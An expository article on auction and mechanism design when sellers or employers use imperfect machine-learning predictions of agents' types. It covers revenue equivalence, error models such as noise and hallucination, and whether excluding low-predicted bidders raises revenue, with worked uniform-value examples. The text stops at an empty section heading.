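# Mechanism design with imperfect AI screening: when predictions of agents' types raise or lower revenue and welfare

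## What a designer can do with a prediction, and the auction theory needed to judge it

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who know things the rule-setter does not. A seller does not know what a buyer would pay, an employer does not know how able an applicant is, and a housing agency does not know which household most needs a flat. The designer sets the rules, and the agents act under them. An agent's type is what the agent knows and the designer does not. A mechanism turns the agents' actions, such as bids, reports or effort, into an outcome, which specifies who gets what and who pays what. In the classical theory, the designer knows only how types are distributed in the population. Machine learning adds a prediction of each individual's type, inferred from past purchases, applications or bids, and some of these predictions are wrong.

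A designer can use a prediction in several ways. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Prescreening in Auctions with Predictions*, study an auctioneer who ranks bidders by predicted value and admits only the top few. Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki (2025), in *Randomly Wrong Signals*, admit every bidder and use the prediction to set each one's price or minimum bid. Caragiannis and Kalantzis (2024), in *Randomized Learning-Augmented Auctions with Revenue Guarantees*, use the prediction in choosing the winner, so a forecast of the highest valuation influences each bidder's chance of getting the item. Outside auctions, an employer can rank applicants by score, a lender can demand more evidence from borrowers whose score is doubtful, and an agency with too few places can allocate them by score.

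### One seller, one item

The sale of a single item illustrates most of what matters in judging these uses. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller, and buyers' values for it are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, meaning every number in that range is equally likely. Each buyer knows their own value, the seller knows only the distribution, and everyone cares about average gains, not risk.

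Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) sets two conditions on the auctions a seller in this position can run. The seller cannot force anyone to take part, so every buyer must expect not to lose by joining (willingness to participate). The seller also cannot stop a buyer from lying, so the rules must make honesty at least as profitable as any lie (incentive compatibility). Although people bid less than their value in many real auctions, the seller can consider only honest mechanisms without missing a better result, because an honest mechanism can reproduce the results of any auction. Myerson calls this the revelation principle. Given any auction and the strategies bidders use in it, the seller could instead ask each bidder for their value, work out the bid that this bidder would have made, and enter that bid on the bidder's behalf. The results would be the same, and a bidder who could gain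 by lying to the seller could already have gained by changing strategy in the original auction.

With one buyer, the best the seller can do is name a price. A price of p sells with probability 1 − p, so average revenue is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. At that price the item goes unsold half the time, even though the buyer values it more than the seller does. After a refusal, the seller would like to make a lower offer, but a buyer who expects the lower offer will refuse the first one. Earning 1/4 therefore depends on commitment, the seller's ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it. Predictions make commitment harder to maintain. Lobel and colleagues show that a seller free to choose any mechanism could take the buyers' entire gain by tying payments to predictions that the buyers cannot verify. They regard such schemes as not credible, and study sellers who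 disclose their predictions.

If the item were always sold, it would create an average value of 1/2. At a price of 1/2, the seller receives 1/4 on average and the buyer keeps 1/8. The remaining 1/8 is lost because the item goes unsold when the buyer's value is below 1/2. Revenue is the seller's 1/4, and welfare is the total value created, 3/8. The buyer's 1/8 is an information rent. A buyer with a value of 0.9 pays only 0.5 because the seller cannot tell this buyer from one with a value of 0.5. A good prediction could reduce that rent.

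### Three auctions with the same revenue

When several people want the item, the seller can run a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, showed that each bidder does best to bid their full value, whatever the others do. Bidding less can lose them a profitable purchase and doesn't lower the price if they win, because someone else's bid sets it. The only extra wins they can get by bidding more are ones where the price is above their value. When everyone bids their value, the price is the second-highest value. For N bidders with values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the average price is (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 1/3 with two bidders and 1/2 with three.

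In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so nobody bids their full value. In Vickrey's equilibrium for the uniform case with N bidders, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value, which is half against one rival and two-thirds against two. The best bid depends on what a bidder believes about their rivals, which matters when a designer selects those rivals.

In an all-pay auction the highest bidder wins, but every bidder pays their bid. This is the usual model of a contest, where losers cannot recover their effort, such as the weeks an architect spends on drawings for a competition. With uniform values, the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N times the value raised to the power N. Against one rival, someone with a value of 1 bids 0.5, while someone with a value of 0.5 bids only 0.125, since weak contestants nearly give up. The average bid is 1/6, so two contestants bid 1/3 in total on average,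 the same revenue as in the other two formats. In a contest, this revenue is the contestants' total effort. If the effort is of no use to anyone, it is also a social cost, to be subtracted from the 2/3 that the item is worth on average to the stronger of two contestants.

The three totals agree because of revenue equivalence. Incentive compatibility requires a bidder's expected gain, or rent, to rise with their value at a rate equal to their probability of winning. Rents therefore depend only on who wins in each case and on the expected gain of a bidder with the lowest possible value. Expected revenue is the winner's expected value minus the bidders' total rents. All three auctions give the item to the bidder who values it most, and all give a bidder with a value of zero no expected gain.

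Revenue equivalence does not always hold with real bidders. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, reports that it failed in laboratory tests in the early 1980s, even when the experimenters controlled the bidders' values. One study of United States Forest Service auctions found higher revenue from sealed bids, but later work found no significant difference. The theorem is better used as a baseline than as a forecast of revenue. It assumes independent values and, for the three auctions above, bidders who look alike to one another. Prescreening disturbs these assumptions, and Sun and colleagues find that the auction format then matters a good deal.

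### Virtual value and the reserve price

Myerson's other tool is the virtual value. For a buyer with value v, it is v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability of a value no higher than v and f(v) is the density at v. For values uniform on [0, 1], it is 2v − 1. The subtracted term accounts for information rent, because to sell to a buyer with value v, the seller must leave slightly more surplus to every possible buyer with a higher value. *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) interprets the virtual value as the marginal revenue of a monopolist, who must cut the price for all customers to win one more.

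Myerson showed that, if the lowest type expects to gain nothing, the expected revenue from any sales mechanism equals the expected virtual value of whoever receives the good (Quint 2023, *Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*). The higher of two uniform values averages 2/3, which gives a virtual value of 1/3, and the highest of three averages 3/4, which gives 1/2. These match the revenues found above by a different method.

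In the uniform case, a buyer with a value below 1/2 has a negative virtual value, so the seller earns more by refusing such buyers. A reserve price, or minimum bid, does this, and the best reserve is 1/2 however many bidders there are. Even without a prediction, a reserve can raise revenue while lowering welfare. With two bidders, it raises revenue from 1/3 to 5/12 but lowers welfare from 2/3 to 7/12, because the item goes unsold a quarter of the time. The bidders together lose 1/6, and only half of that goes to the seller.

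A prediction can also make the revenue-maximising auction differ from the welfare-maximising one, because it makes bidders look different from one another. Suppose the seller learns that Ann's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and Ben's is uniform between 0 and 2. For a value v, Ann's virtual value is 2v − 1 and Ben's is 2v − 2. If Ann's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 1.2, her virtual value is 0.6 and his is 0.4, so the revenue-maximising auction gives the item to Ann, though Ben values it 50% more. Myerson explains that handicapping Ben in this way discourages bidders like him from understating high values.

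### The case for one more bidder

Bulow and Klemperer found that skill in setting a reserve price is worth less than one extra bidder. An auction with N + 1 bidders and no reserve earns more on average than the best mechanism of any kind with N bidders. When values are uniform on [0, 1], expected revenue is 1/3 with two bidders and no reserve, compared with 1/4 with one bidder and the ideal reserve. It is 1/2 with three bidders and no reserve, compared with 5/12 with two bidders and the ideal reserve.

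The proof starts with a seller who has one buyer and sets the best price. Her expected revenue is the average of the larger of the buyer's virtual value and zero. If she adds a second bidder and drops the reserve, it becomes the average of the larger of the two bidders' virtual values. The second bidder's virtual value averages zero, because a price of zero would sell to everyone and bring in nothing. The seller has therefore replaced a fixed zero with a random number that averages zero, and she takes that number only when it is larger than the first buyer's virtual value, so her expected revenue cannot fall.

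Bulow and Klemperer applied the theorem to the 1993 sale of Paramount. Paramount's board had agreed to terms with Viacom that discouraged a rival bid from QVC, and it argued that shutting out other bidders had brought a higher price than an open auction would. The Delaware courts sided with QVC, and the theorem supports their decision.

The result is the standard argument against excluding bidders, and anyone who wants to use a prediction to exclude them has to answer it. It requires that bidders be alike in advance, that virtual values rise with values, and that the extra bidder be serious, meaning willing to pay at least what the item is worth to the seller. The comparison with every possible mechanism also requires that bidders' information be independent. If the second bidder is serious only with probability p, the two-bidder auction earns p/3, which matches the single buyer's 1/4 only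 when p reaches 0.75. A screener that can spot unserious bidders could therefore help. The theorem also assumes that the newcomer is no weaker on average than the rest, whereas a screener turns away bidders with low predictions, so the theorem does not settle every case.

The 1996 argument also leaves out the cost of taking part. Bulow and Klemperer (2009) included it in *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?*, where they compared a simple auction with a process in which potential buyers decide in turn whether to enter. The sequential process was always more efficient, but the auction usually brought in more money.

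### When free information cannot hurt

An older argument, by contrast, implies that a free prediction cannot hurt a designer who uses it correctly and whose subjects do not react to it. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if every result attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) restates Blackwell's theorem: one source of information is at least as good as another for a lone decision-maker in every possible problem if and only if the decision-maker could imitate the second source by scrambling signals from the first. A designer can scramble any prediction until it carries no information, which amounts to ignoring it, so having the prediction is at least as good as having none.

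Suppose an unreliable tool labels the single buyer "high" (value above 1/2) or "low". With probability a, the tool's accuracy, the label is correct; otherwise it is a coin toss. The coin toss is a simple case of what Lobel and colleagues call a hallucination, as distinct from measurement noise. A seller who understands this keeps the price at 1/2 after "high" and charges 1/(2(1 + a)) after "low". Average revenue is then one-eighth of (1 + a) + 1/(1 + a). This is never less than 1/4 and rises to 5/16 when the label is always right. At an accuracy of 0.2 it is about 0.254, a very small gain over 1/4.

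Suppose the seller misuses the label by treating it as infallible and charging 1/4 after every "low". Revenue becomes (7 + 3a)/32, which is less than the 1/4 the seller would earn without the software whenever accuracy a is below one-third. Misuse of this kind is hard to rule out. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves that, with more than two possible states of the world, the only continuous ways of revising beliefs that guarantee better information never hurts are Bayes' rule and never changing one's mind. In a pricing example from Lobel and colleagues, a seller who charges the predicted value loses the sale if the prediction is even slightly too high, and revenue can collapse.

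The guarantee also fails when the agents respond. Suppose the label is perfect, the seller has committed to charging 1/4 after "low", and buyers find that they can pass for "low" at no cost. They all do so, and revenue falls to 3/16, again below what the seller earned with no prediction. The guarantee can also fail merely because others know the designer is informed, a point that Lehrer and Rosenberg credit to Neyman. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) opens with a familiar case in which the second mover is hurt by seeing the first mover's move. For example, a firm that can observe its rival's new factory may have to produce less, and the rival builds a larger factory for that reason. Sun and colleagues point out that in an auction with prescreening, admitted bidders learn that they rank among the top predictions, and so revise their beliefs about the other admitted bidders.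 This doesn't change bids in a second-price auction, where bidding one's true value is best whatever the others bid, but it does in the other two formats.

Such harm does not occur in every game. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that extra information never hurts its owner in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which extra information benefits everyone. A designer cannot assume that a given market is either kind of game.

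Other screeners may react too. When several firms bid on the same oil tract, the winner tends to be the one that most overestimated its value, a problem called the winner's curse. The Royal Swedish Academy describes studies of American offshore leases that match the theory. Firms that owned the neighbouring tract, and so knew more, made money on average, while the rest only broke even and lost money when the neighbours did not bid. Lenders who score the same applicants are in a similar position. If one gets a better model, the applicants it refuses make up more of the other lenders' pool, so those lenders have reason to change their terms.

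Blackwell's theorem concerns only the decision-maker's own payoff. A seller with a perfect prediction of the buyer's exact value will charge that value. Revenue doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, and welfare rises from 3/8 to 1/2 because every sale now takes place, but the buyer's rent falls from 1/8 to zero. Half of the seller's gain is new value and half is a transfer from the buyer. A cruder high-or-low label that is always right instead raises the average rent, from 4/32 to 5/32, because high-value buyers still pay 1/2 and some low-value buyers can now buy the item at 1/4.

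## Describing how the predictor errs

When a tool predicts that a buyer's value is 0.9, what the seller should believe before setting a price or choosing which buyers to invite depends on how the tool errs. A tool that is always close to the truth can have the same average error as one that is usually exact but sometimes guesses, but the same prediction from each justifies different beliefs about the buyer's value. Designers mostly choose among four descriptions of error: measurement noise, hallucination, yes/no misclassification, and arbitrary error with no known probability.

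### Noise and hallucination

Measurement noise pushes a prediction somewhat above or below the true type. The usual model is s = v + e, where s is the prediction, v is the true type, and e is a random error that averages zero and does not depend on v. A designer who later learns the true types of a sample of agents can recognise noise because the errors cluster around zero and large ones are rare.

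When predictions are noisy, the designer should move an unusually high one towards the population mean, because it is probably due partly to a positive error. If values and errors both follow bell curves, the weight on the prediction is the variance of the values divided by the sum of the variances of the values and the errors. When the errors have a quarter of the variance of the values, the weight is 0.8. With a population mean of 0.5, a prediction of 0.9 then gives an estimate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the designer's belief is a bell curve centred on 0.82.

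Hallucination works differently. In the simplest version, which Sun and colleagues and Lobel and colleagues both analyse, the prediction equals the true value with probability a. Otherwise it is a random draw from the population that has nothing to do with this agent. (Readers of both papers should beware of the letter gamma, which stands for accuracy in the first and for the probability of hallucination in the second.)

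The posterior mean, which is the designer's best estimate after seeing the prediction, follows in three steps. Correct predictions and hallucinations both follow the population's distribution, so a prediction of 0.9 is no likelier to come from one than from the other, relative to how common each is. The probability that it is correct therefore stays at a. If it is correct, the value is s. If it is a hallucination, the designer has learned nothing, and the value averages the population mean, μ. Hence

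E[v | s] = a × s + (1 − a) × μ.

For values uniform between 0 and 1, a prediction of 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.82 when a = 0.8 and 0.62 when a = 0.3.

The first of these estimates is the same as the one under noise, but it comes from a different distribution of likely values. Hallucination puts a probability of 0.8 exactly at 0.9 and spreads the other 0.2 evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that the value is at least 0.9 is 82% under hallucination but only about 27% under noise, if the bell curve of values is as wide as the uniform distribution. The chance that the value is below 0.5 is 10% under hallucination and less than 1% under noise. The best price depends more on chances like these than on the mean. Lobel and colleagues' full model includes both kinds of error, which spreads the 0.8 narrowly around the prediction.

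To identify hallucination, a designer again needs a sample with known true types. The errors should show a spike at or near zero and a wide scatter elsewhere, and the spike's share of the sample is a. The designer can also check the spread of the predictions, because noise makes them more spread out than the true values, whereas hallucination leaves the spread unchanged. In the simplest version, the correlation between predictions and true values also equals a.

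Lobel and colleagues relate their model to statistician Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, in which most observations follow a known pattern and a small share come from a second source. Huber left the second source unspecified and looked for estimators that perform well whatever it is. Lobel and colleagues specify it, which lets them calculate an exact posterior but requires them to assume what the hallucinations look like.

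### Yes/no labels

Many screening tools produce only a label, such as "creditworthy" or "not creditworthy". Two rates describe such a tool's errors: the share of suitable applicants it rejects (exclusion errors) and the share of unsuitable applicants it accepts (inclusion errors). Estimating both requires knowing the true status of some applicants with each label, but outcomes for rejected applicants are often missing.

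The probability that an applicant is suitable, given the tool's label, also depends on how common suitable applicants are. Suppose both error rates are 10%. If 20 applicants in 100 are suitable, the tool accepts 18 of them and 8 of the others, so an accepted applicant is suitable with probability 18/26, or 69%. If only 5 in 100 are suitable, that probability falls to 32%.

A hallucinating predictor becomes a classifier once the designer sets a cut-off, and its two error rates are then usually unequal. Suppose a = 0.8 and the designer wants the top fifth of applicants. The tool misses 16% of suitable applicants because it hallucinates a value in the bottom four-fifths for them, and it lets in 4% of unsuitable applicants. Among 100 applicants, each kind of error affects about three people, but a suitable applicant is four times as likely as an unsuitable one to be misclassified.

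### Errors with no known probability

Xu and Lu (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Predictions*, assign no probabilities to errors, so a prediction may be right or wrong by any amount. This description requires no data, but it gives the designer no basis for a belief about the agent. The designer can therefore only compare what a mechanism guarantees when predictions are correct (consistency) and when they are arbitrarily wrong (robustness). This approach suits a tool with no track record, or one used in conditions unlike those it was tested in.

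Total error can also be too pessimistic a measure. Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design*, consider agents who live at 0 or 1 on a line, and a tool that locates all of them correctly except one, whom it places very far away. Total error is enormous, though nearly every prediction is perfect. They propose "mostly approximately correct" predictions, where at most a share δ may be wrong by any amount and the rest lie within ε of the truth. The designer can get both numbers by testing the tool, and the errors need not be independent, unlike in the hallucination model. The designer still has no probability distribution for any one agent, but can choose statistics that a few bad predictions cannot ruin. For example, one bad prediction can move the mean any distance, but the median can move arbitrarily far only if at least half the predictions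 are bad.

### Equal average errors, different decisions

Developers most readily supply a predictor's average error, but predictors that err in these different ways can have the same average error. Suppose abilities are uniform between 0 and 1 and an employer can choose between two tools. The first is always off by exactly 0.1, as often above as below. The second is exact 70% of the time and hallucinates 30% of the time. Two random draws from the population differ by 1/3 on average, so the second tool's average error is also 0.1.

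An applicant now gets a prediction of 0.8 for a post that requires an ability of 0.6. With the first tool, the applicant's ability is either 0.7 or 0.9, so the employer can hire without further checks. With the second, there is an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that the applicant is too weak, so a work test may be worth its cost. If the post requires 0.75 instead, the first tool is riskier, with a 50% chance that the applicant falls short, compared with 22.5% for the second.

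Language models with the same error rate can also differ in how serious their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the answers of 21 models to 10,000 factual questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. In Wang's fitted curves for the more serious errors, each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by about 4.5 for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral, so DeepSeek's errors are more often severe. The results are sensitive to the choice of scale, because the ranking of models changed greatly when Wang used a coarser one.

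### Calibration and ranking

A predictor is calibrated if, among cases that receive the same prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the outcome is yes or no, someone who acts on a calibrated probability as if it were the best possible forecast will, on average, suffer exactly the loss they expected, and could not have done better with any other rule based on the prediction alone.

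Raw predictions from a hallucinating tool are not calibrated. When a = 0.8, for example, buyers with a prediction of 0.9 have an average value of 0.82. The posterior mean is calibrated, but calibration doesn't make a tool informative, since a tool that gives every buyer the population average is calibrated too. A calibrated mean also fully describes the chances of a yes/no outcome, but not those of a type that can take many values. The noisy tool and the hallucinating tool can both produce a calibrated 0.82 and still differ about the chance of a value above 0.9.

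Calibration can support guarantees even without a full model of the errors. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) studies a skier who must rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. If the forecast of a long season is perfectly calibrated and has a mean squared error of 0.01, the skier can keep the expected ratio of their cost to the lowest possible cost in hindsight at or below 1.2.

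A designer who is only drawing up a shortlist needs the right order more than the right numbers, and reducing the error in the numbers may do little to improve the order. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) reports that rescaling one Llama model's estimates to match the distribution of true scores cut its average error from 10.95 to 8.25, but across the models tested the correlation with true scores mostly rose only a little. Two sets of predictions can also have the same average error but order people differently. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Predictions of 3 and 3 miss by one point each, and so do predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

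Some decisions do not require predictions about individuals. *Auctions with Price Predictions* (2026) describes a market in which one buyer has a value of 1 and every other buyer's value is either 1 or slightly more, with equal probability. If there are three buyers, the higher value is 1.2 and the seller has a copy for each buyer, then a price of 1 earns 3, while a price of 1.2 earns at most 2.4. The best price is always 1, even though nobody can predict the individual values.

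Sun and colleagues point out that, under hallucination, ranking agents by prediction gives the same order as ranking them by posterior mean. This holds only if accuracy is the same for everyone. If a = 0.3 for one applicant with a prediction of 0.9, and a = 0.8 for another with a prediction of 0.75, their posterior means are 0.62 and 0.70, so the second should rank higher. Sun and colleagues defend equal accuracy on the grounds that a designer usually applies one model to everybody. But one model can be more accurate for some people than for others. Peng and colleagues built language-model copies of survey respondents and found the copies more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

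Overall calibration figures can hide differences between groups. Suppose a tool predicts a 70% chance of repayment for everyone in two equally large groups, but 90% of one group and 50% of the other repay. The tool looks perfectly calibrated overall. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) reports that language models can have quite different calibration errors on inputs with similar confidence. A designer has to check accuracy within groups, and may have to look for groups that nobody defined in advance.

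### Hallucinations that do not resemble the population

The posterior formula also assumes that hallucinations follow the same distribution as true values. Lobel and colleagues show how to correct it when they do not. Let f(s) be the frequency of s among true values and g(s) its frequency among hallucinations. The probability that a prediction s is correct is then

a × f(s) / [a × f(s) + (1 − a) × g(s)],

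and this replaces a in the posterior mean. Predictions that the tool tends to produce when it hallucinates deserve less trust.

Language models favor certain outputs. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of a model that produces 7 in 60% of trials when someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10. Suppose that true scores are equally common from 1 to 10, that half of a tool's scores are hallucinations, and that 60% of these are 7s, with the rest spread equally among the other numbers. The probability that a score is not a hallucination is then 1/7 for a 7 and 9/13 for a 6. The expected true score is 5.71 after a 7 and 5.85 after a 6, so the designer should prefer applicants who score 6 to those who score 7. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that never reverses the order of predictions, can at best treat the two scores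 as equal.

Earnings records supply estimates of these quantities, although their errors come from record matching rather than a prediction model. *Errors in survey and administrative data on employment earnings* (Bollinger, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) studied survey answers linked to tax records in Austria and the United Kingdom. About 3% of the linked tax records belonged to the wrong person, an error that resembles a hallucination, and many correctly linked records contained ordinary noise. The wrong records came mostly from much lower earners. With the Austrian estimates, the reweighting formula implies that the chance of a record belonging to the wrong person is about 1 in 200 near average earnings and slightly over half at €1,800 a year.

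Even a small share of mismatched records can make tax data less reliable than a survey. In *Measurement Error in Earnings Data*, Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2021) replicated an analysis of Swedish data with a 4% mismatch rate. The squared correlation with true earnings was 0.49 for the tax records and 0.69 for the survey. An estimate that combined both sources and accounted for which records were probably mismatched reached 0.98 in simulations from the fitted model.

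Separating the two kinds of error is difficult without known true values. These studies treat near-exact agreement between the survey and the tax record as proof that both are right. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, found that the results depend to some extent on the share of records assumed to be free of error. The results also depend on the model. When Bollinger and colleagues used a model that omitted noise in the tax records, the estimated rate of wrong links in the United Kingdom rose from 2.9% to 6.4%.

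### Do real predictors hallucinate in this way?

Some predictors guess when they don't know the answer, at least part of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that training and testing reward plausible guesses over admitting ignorance. Their theory also predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. If so, accuracy should vary with how much the model has seen about each person, which is another reason to doubt that a single value of *a* fits everyone.

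Tools that read documents tend to be either exactly right or plainly wrong, but many of their errors are not hallucinations in Lobel and colleagues' sense. Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, used language models to read handwritten scores from medical forms. Their best system read about 97% of the scores correctly on attention-deficit questionnaires, but only 69% on a page where patients had drawn a clock. On the clock page, 62% of the errors came from ambiguous drawings that the model had read reasonably, so those answers still depended on the evidence. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a test of document reading, found models that invented missing values and models that confused digits or entered a net total as the gross amount. Only the invented values match the hallucination model, because a misread digit still depends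 on the true value, even if it turns 1,800 into 7,800.

The study by Peng and colleagues comes closest to predicting private types, and its results fit neither noise nor hallucination. Peng and colleagues gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. The correlation between predicted and actual answers averaged 0.20 across 164 outcomes. For 154 of them, the predictions varied less than the real answers, because they stayed close to what the language model would have answered without any personal information. Under the simplest hallucination model, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that a fifth of the predictions were exact and that the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

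For such a tool, a weight of 0.2 on the prediction would shrink estimates that the model has already shrunk. The best linear estimate multiplies a prediction's distance from the average prediction by the correlation between predictions and true types, times the ratio of the true types' standard deviation to the predictions'. If the correlation is 0.2 and the predictions vary half as much as the true types, the right weight is 0.4. A designer who has a sample of true types can estimate this weight by regressing them on the predictions, without assuming that the errors are hallucinations.

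## Deciding whether to exclude bidders from an ordinary auction

Sun and colleagues study whether a seller should turn away the bidders with the lowest predictions, a question that Bulow and Klemperer's argument for one more bidder does not settle. In their model, m bidders have values drawn independently from the same distribution. The seller announces a number n ≥ 2, then receives a prediction for each bidder and admits the n bidders with the highest predictions. The predictions follow the simplest hallucination model, with accuracy a. Bidders know a and n and learn who was admitted, but they never see the predictions. In first-price and second-price auctions, exclusion never raises revenue in this model, however accurate the predictor. The next section covers all-pay contests, where the result is different.

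### What admission tells a bidder

Suppose that three bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, the seller admits two, and the predictor is perfect. An admitted bidder with a value of 0.5 can infer that the excluded bidder's value is below both 0.5 and the other admitted bidder's value, x. The chance of this is the smaller of x and 0.5, so the bidder should now consider low values of x less likely. The chance that x is below 0.5 falls from 50% to about 33%. With an accuracy of 0.8, it falls only to 36%, because a hallucination may have led the seller to admit either bidder.

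Sun and colleagues show that this reasoning works in general. A bidder's belief about the other admitted bidders is proportional to the original distribution multiplied by the probability that this particular group would be admitted. They also show that a single joint distribution of values generates the beliefs of every admitted bidder:

g(v₁, …, vₙ) = C(m, n) × ψ(v₁, …, vₙ) × f(v₁) × … × f(vₙ).

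Here f is the original density, C(m, n) is the number of possible shortlists, and ψ is the probability that these n bidders' predictions all exceed everyone else's, given the n bidders' values. In the example with a perfect predictor, g is three times the smaller of the two values.

An auction with prescreening therefore produces the same bids and expected revenue as an ordinary auction among n bidders whose values are drawn from g. These values are correlated, even though the original values were independent. The equivalence requires the seller to commit to n before seeing any predictions. If the seller chose n afterwards, bidders would learn something about the predictions from n.

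Auction theorists usually handle correlated values by assuming affiliation, which roughly means that a high value for one bidder always makes high values for the others more likely. The values in g are affiliated when the predictor is perfect, but not in general when it makes mistakes. Sun and colleagues therefore could not use the standard theorems for affiliated values and had to work out the equilibria themselves.

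### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the admitted bidders still bid their values, so revenue is the second-highest value among them. A shortlist of three includes everyone on the shortlist of two that the same predictions would produce. Adding the third bidder can therefore raise revenue but cannot lower it. Sun and colleagues prove this by comparing probability distributions, but it holds in every individual case, whatever errors the predictor makes.

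The three-bidder example shows how much exclusion costs. Let h = 1 − a be the probability of a hallucination. Revenue with two admitted bidders is the average of the lower of their values, and there are four cases:

- Both predictions are correct, with probability a². The lower value averages 1/2.
- Only the higher prediction is correct, with probability ah. The lower value averages 9/20.
- Only the lower prediction is correct, with probability ah. The lower value averages 7/20.
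- Both are hallucinations, with probability h². The lower value averages 1/3.

Weighting the cases gives an expected revenue of 1/2 − h/5 + h²/30. The two admitted values add up to 5/4 − h/4 on average, so the winner's value averages 3/4 − h/20 − h²/30. The bidders' total gain is the winner's value minus revenue.

| Bidders admitted | Accuracy | Revenue | Winner's value | Bidders' total gain | Chance that the highest-value bidder is excluded |
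|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 33% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.408 | 0.717 | 0.308 | 15% |
| Two | 0.8 | 0.461 | 0.739 | 0.277 | 6% |
| Two | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0% |
| All three | any | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0% |

Excluding bidders with a perfect predictor earns the seller only as much revenue as admitting everyone. At an accuracy of 0.8, exclusion lowers revenue by 0.039, or nearly 8%. Only 0.011 of this is value lost by giving the item to someone other than the bidder who values it most. The other 0.027 goes to the bidders, because the winner often faces a weaker runner-up and pays less.

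A seller who judges the screener by the admitted bidders' average value would miss this loss. At the same accuracy, that average is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the whole pool. Sun and colleagues prove that, in general, admitting fewer bidders raises the average value of those admitted but lowers the distributions of the highest value, the second-highest and so on. The price in a second-price auction depends on the second-highest value.

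The result also holds for several identical items if each bidder wants one and the winners all pay the highest losing bid. A later version of the paper adds reserve prices. The case-by-case argument also applies to a second-price auction with the same fixed reserve for everyone. The seller has no reason to exclude a bidder there, since an extra bidder can lead to a sale that would otherwise have failed or raise the price, but cannot lower revenue.

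### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, exclusion can also change how people bid. A bidder who bids slightly more wins a little more often but pays more for each win. The best bid therefore depends on the probability density of the highest rival value at the bidder's own value, divided by the probability that all rivals have lower values. The higher this ratio, the closer people bid to their values. With uniform values, the ratio for a bidder with value v is 2/v against two randomly chosen rivals and 1/v against one, so the bidder bids two-thirds of v in the first case and half of v in the second.

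With a perfect predictor and two admitted bidders, the ratio is still 2/v, so bidders still bid two-thirds of their value even though each faces only one rival. A bid affects profit only when it wins, and a bidder who beats the admitted rival would also have beaten the excluded bidder, whose value is lower. When a bidder with value v wins, the rival is therefore the stronger of two people with values below v, as in the full auction. Revenue stays at 1/2, and in general a first-price seller with a perfect predictor earns the same from any number of admitted bidders.

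When the predictor is sometimes wrong, an admitted bidder's strongest rival may be among the excluded bidders. Sun and colleagues prove that the ratio with exclusion is never higher than the ratio without it, so every admitted bidder bids the same or less. The highest admitted value also tends to be lower, and both effects reduce revenue. In the example with an accuracy of 0.8, a bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.63 instead of 0.67, and expected revenue is about 0.465 instead of 0.5.

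This proof covers fewer cases than the second-price argument. It assumes an equilibrium in which all bidders follow the same rule and bid more when their values are higher. Sun and colleagues show that one exists when accuracy is 0 or 1, and for some three-bidder cases in between, including the uniform case. If accuracy varies from bidder to bidder, such an equilibrium generally does not exist. They extend the result to other kinds of prediction error, provided that higher predictions mean higher expected values, predictions have the same distribution as values, and a further technical condition holds.

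A seller who can redesign the whole auction may have a reason to exclude someone. Exclusion makes bidders' values correlated, and the seller can then sometimes set payments that take the bidders' entire expected gain. Sun and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the seller does best either by admitting everyone to Myerson's optimal auction or by excluding exactly one bidder and using these payments. Those conditions fail in the three-bidder example with a perfect predictor. The scheme also charges losers, and its payments depend on exactly how the predictor errs, so few sellers could use it.

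### When bidding is costly

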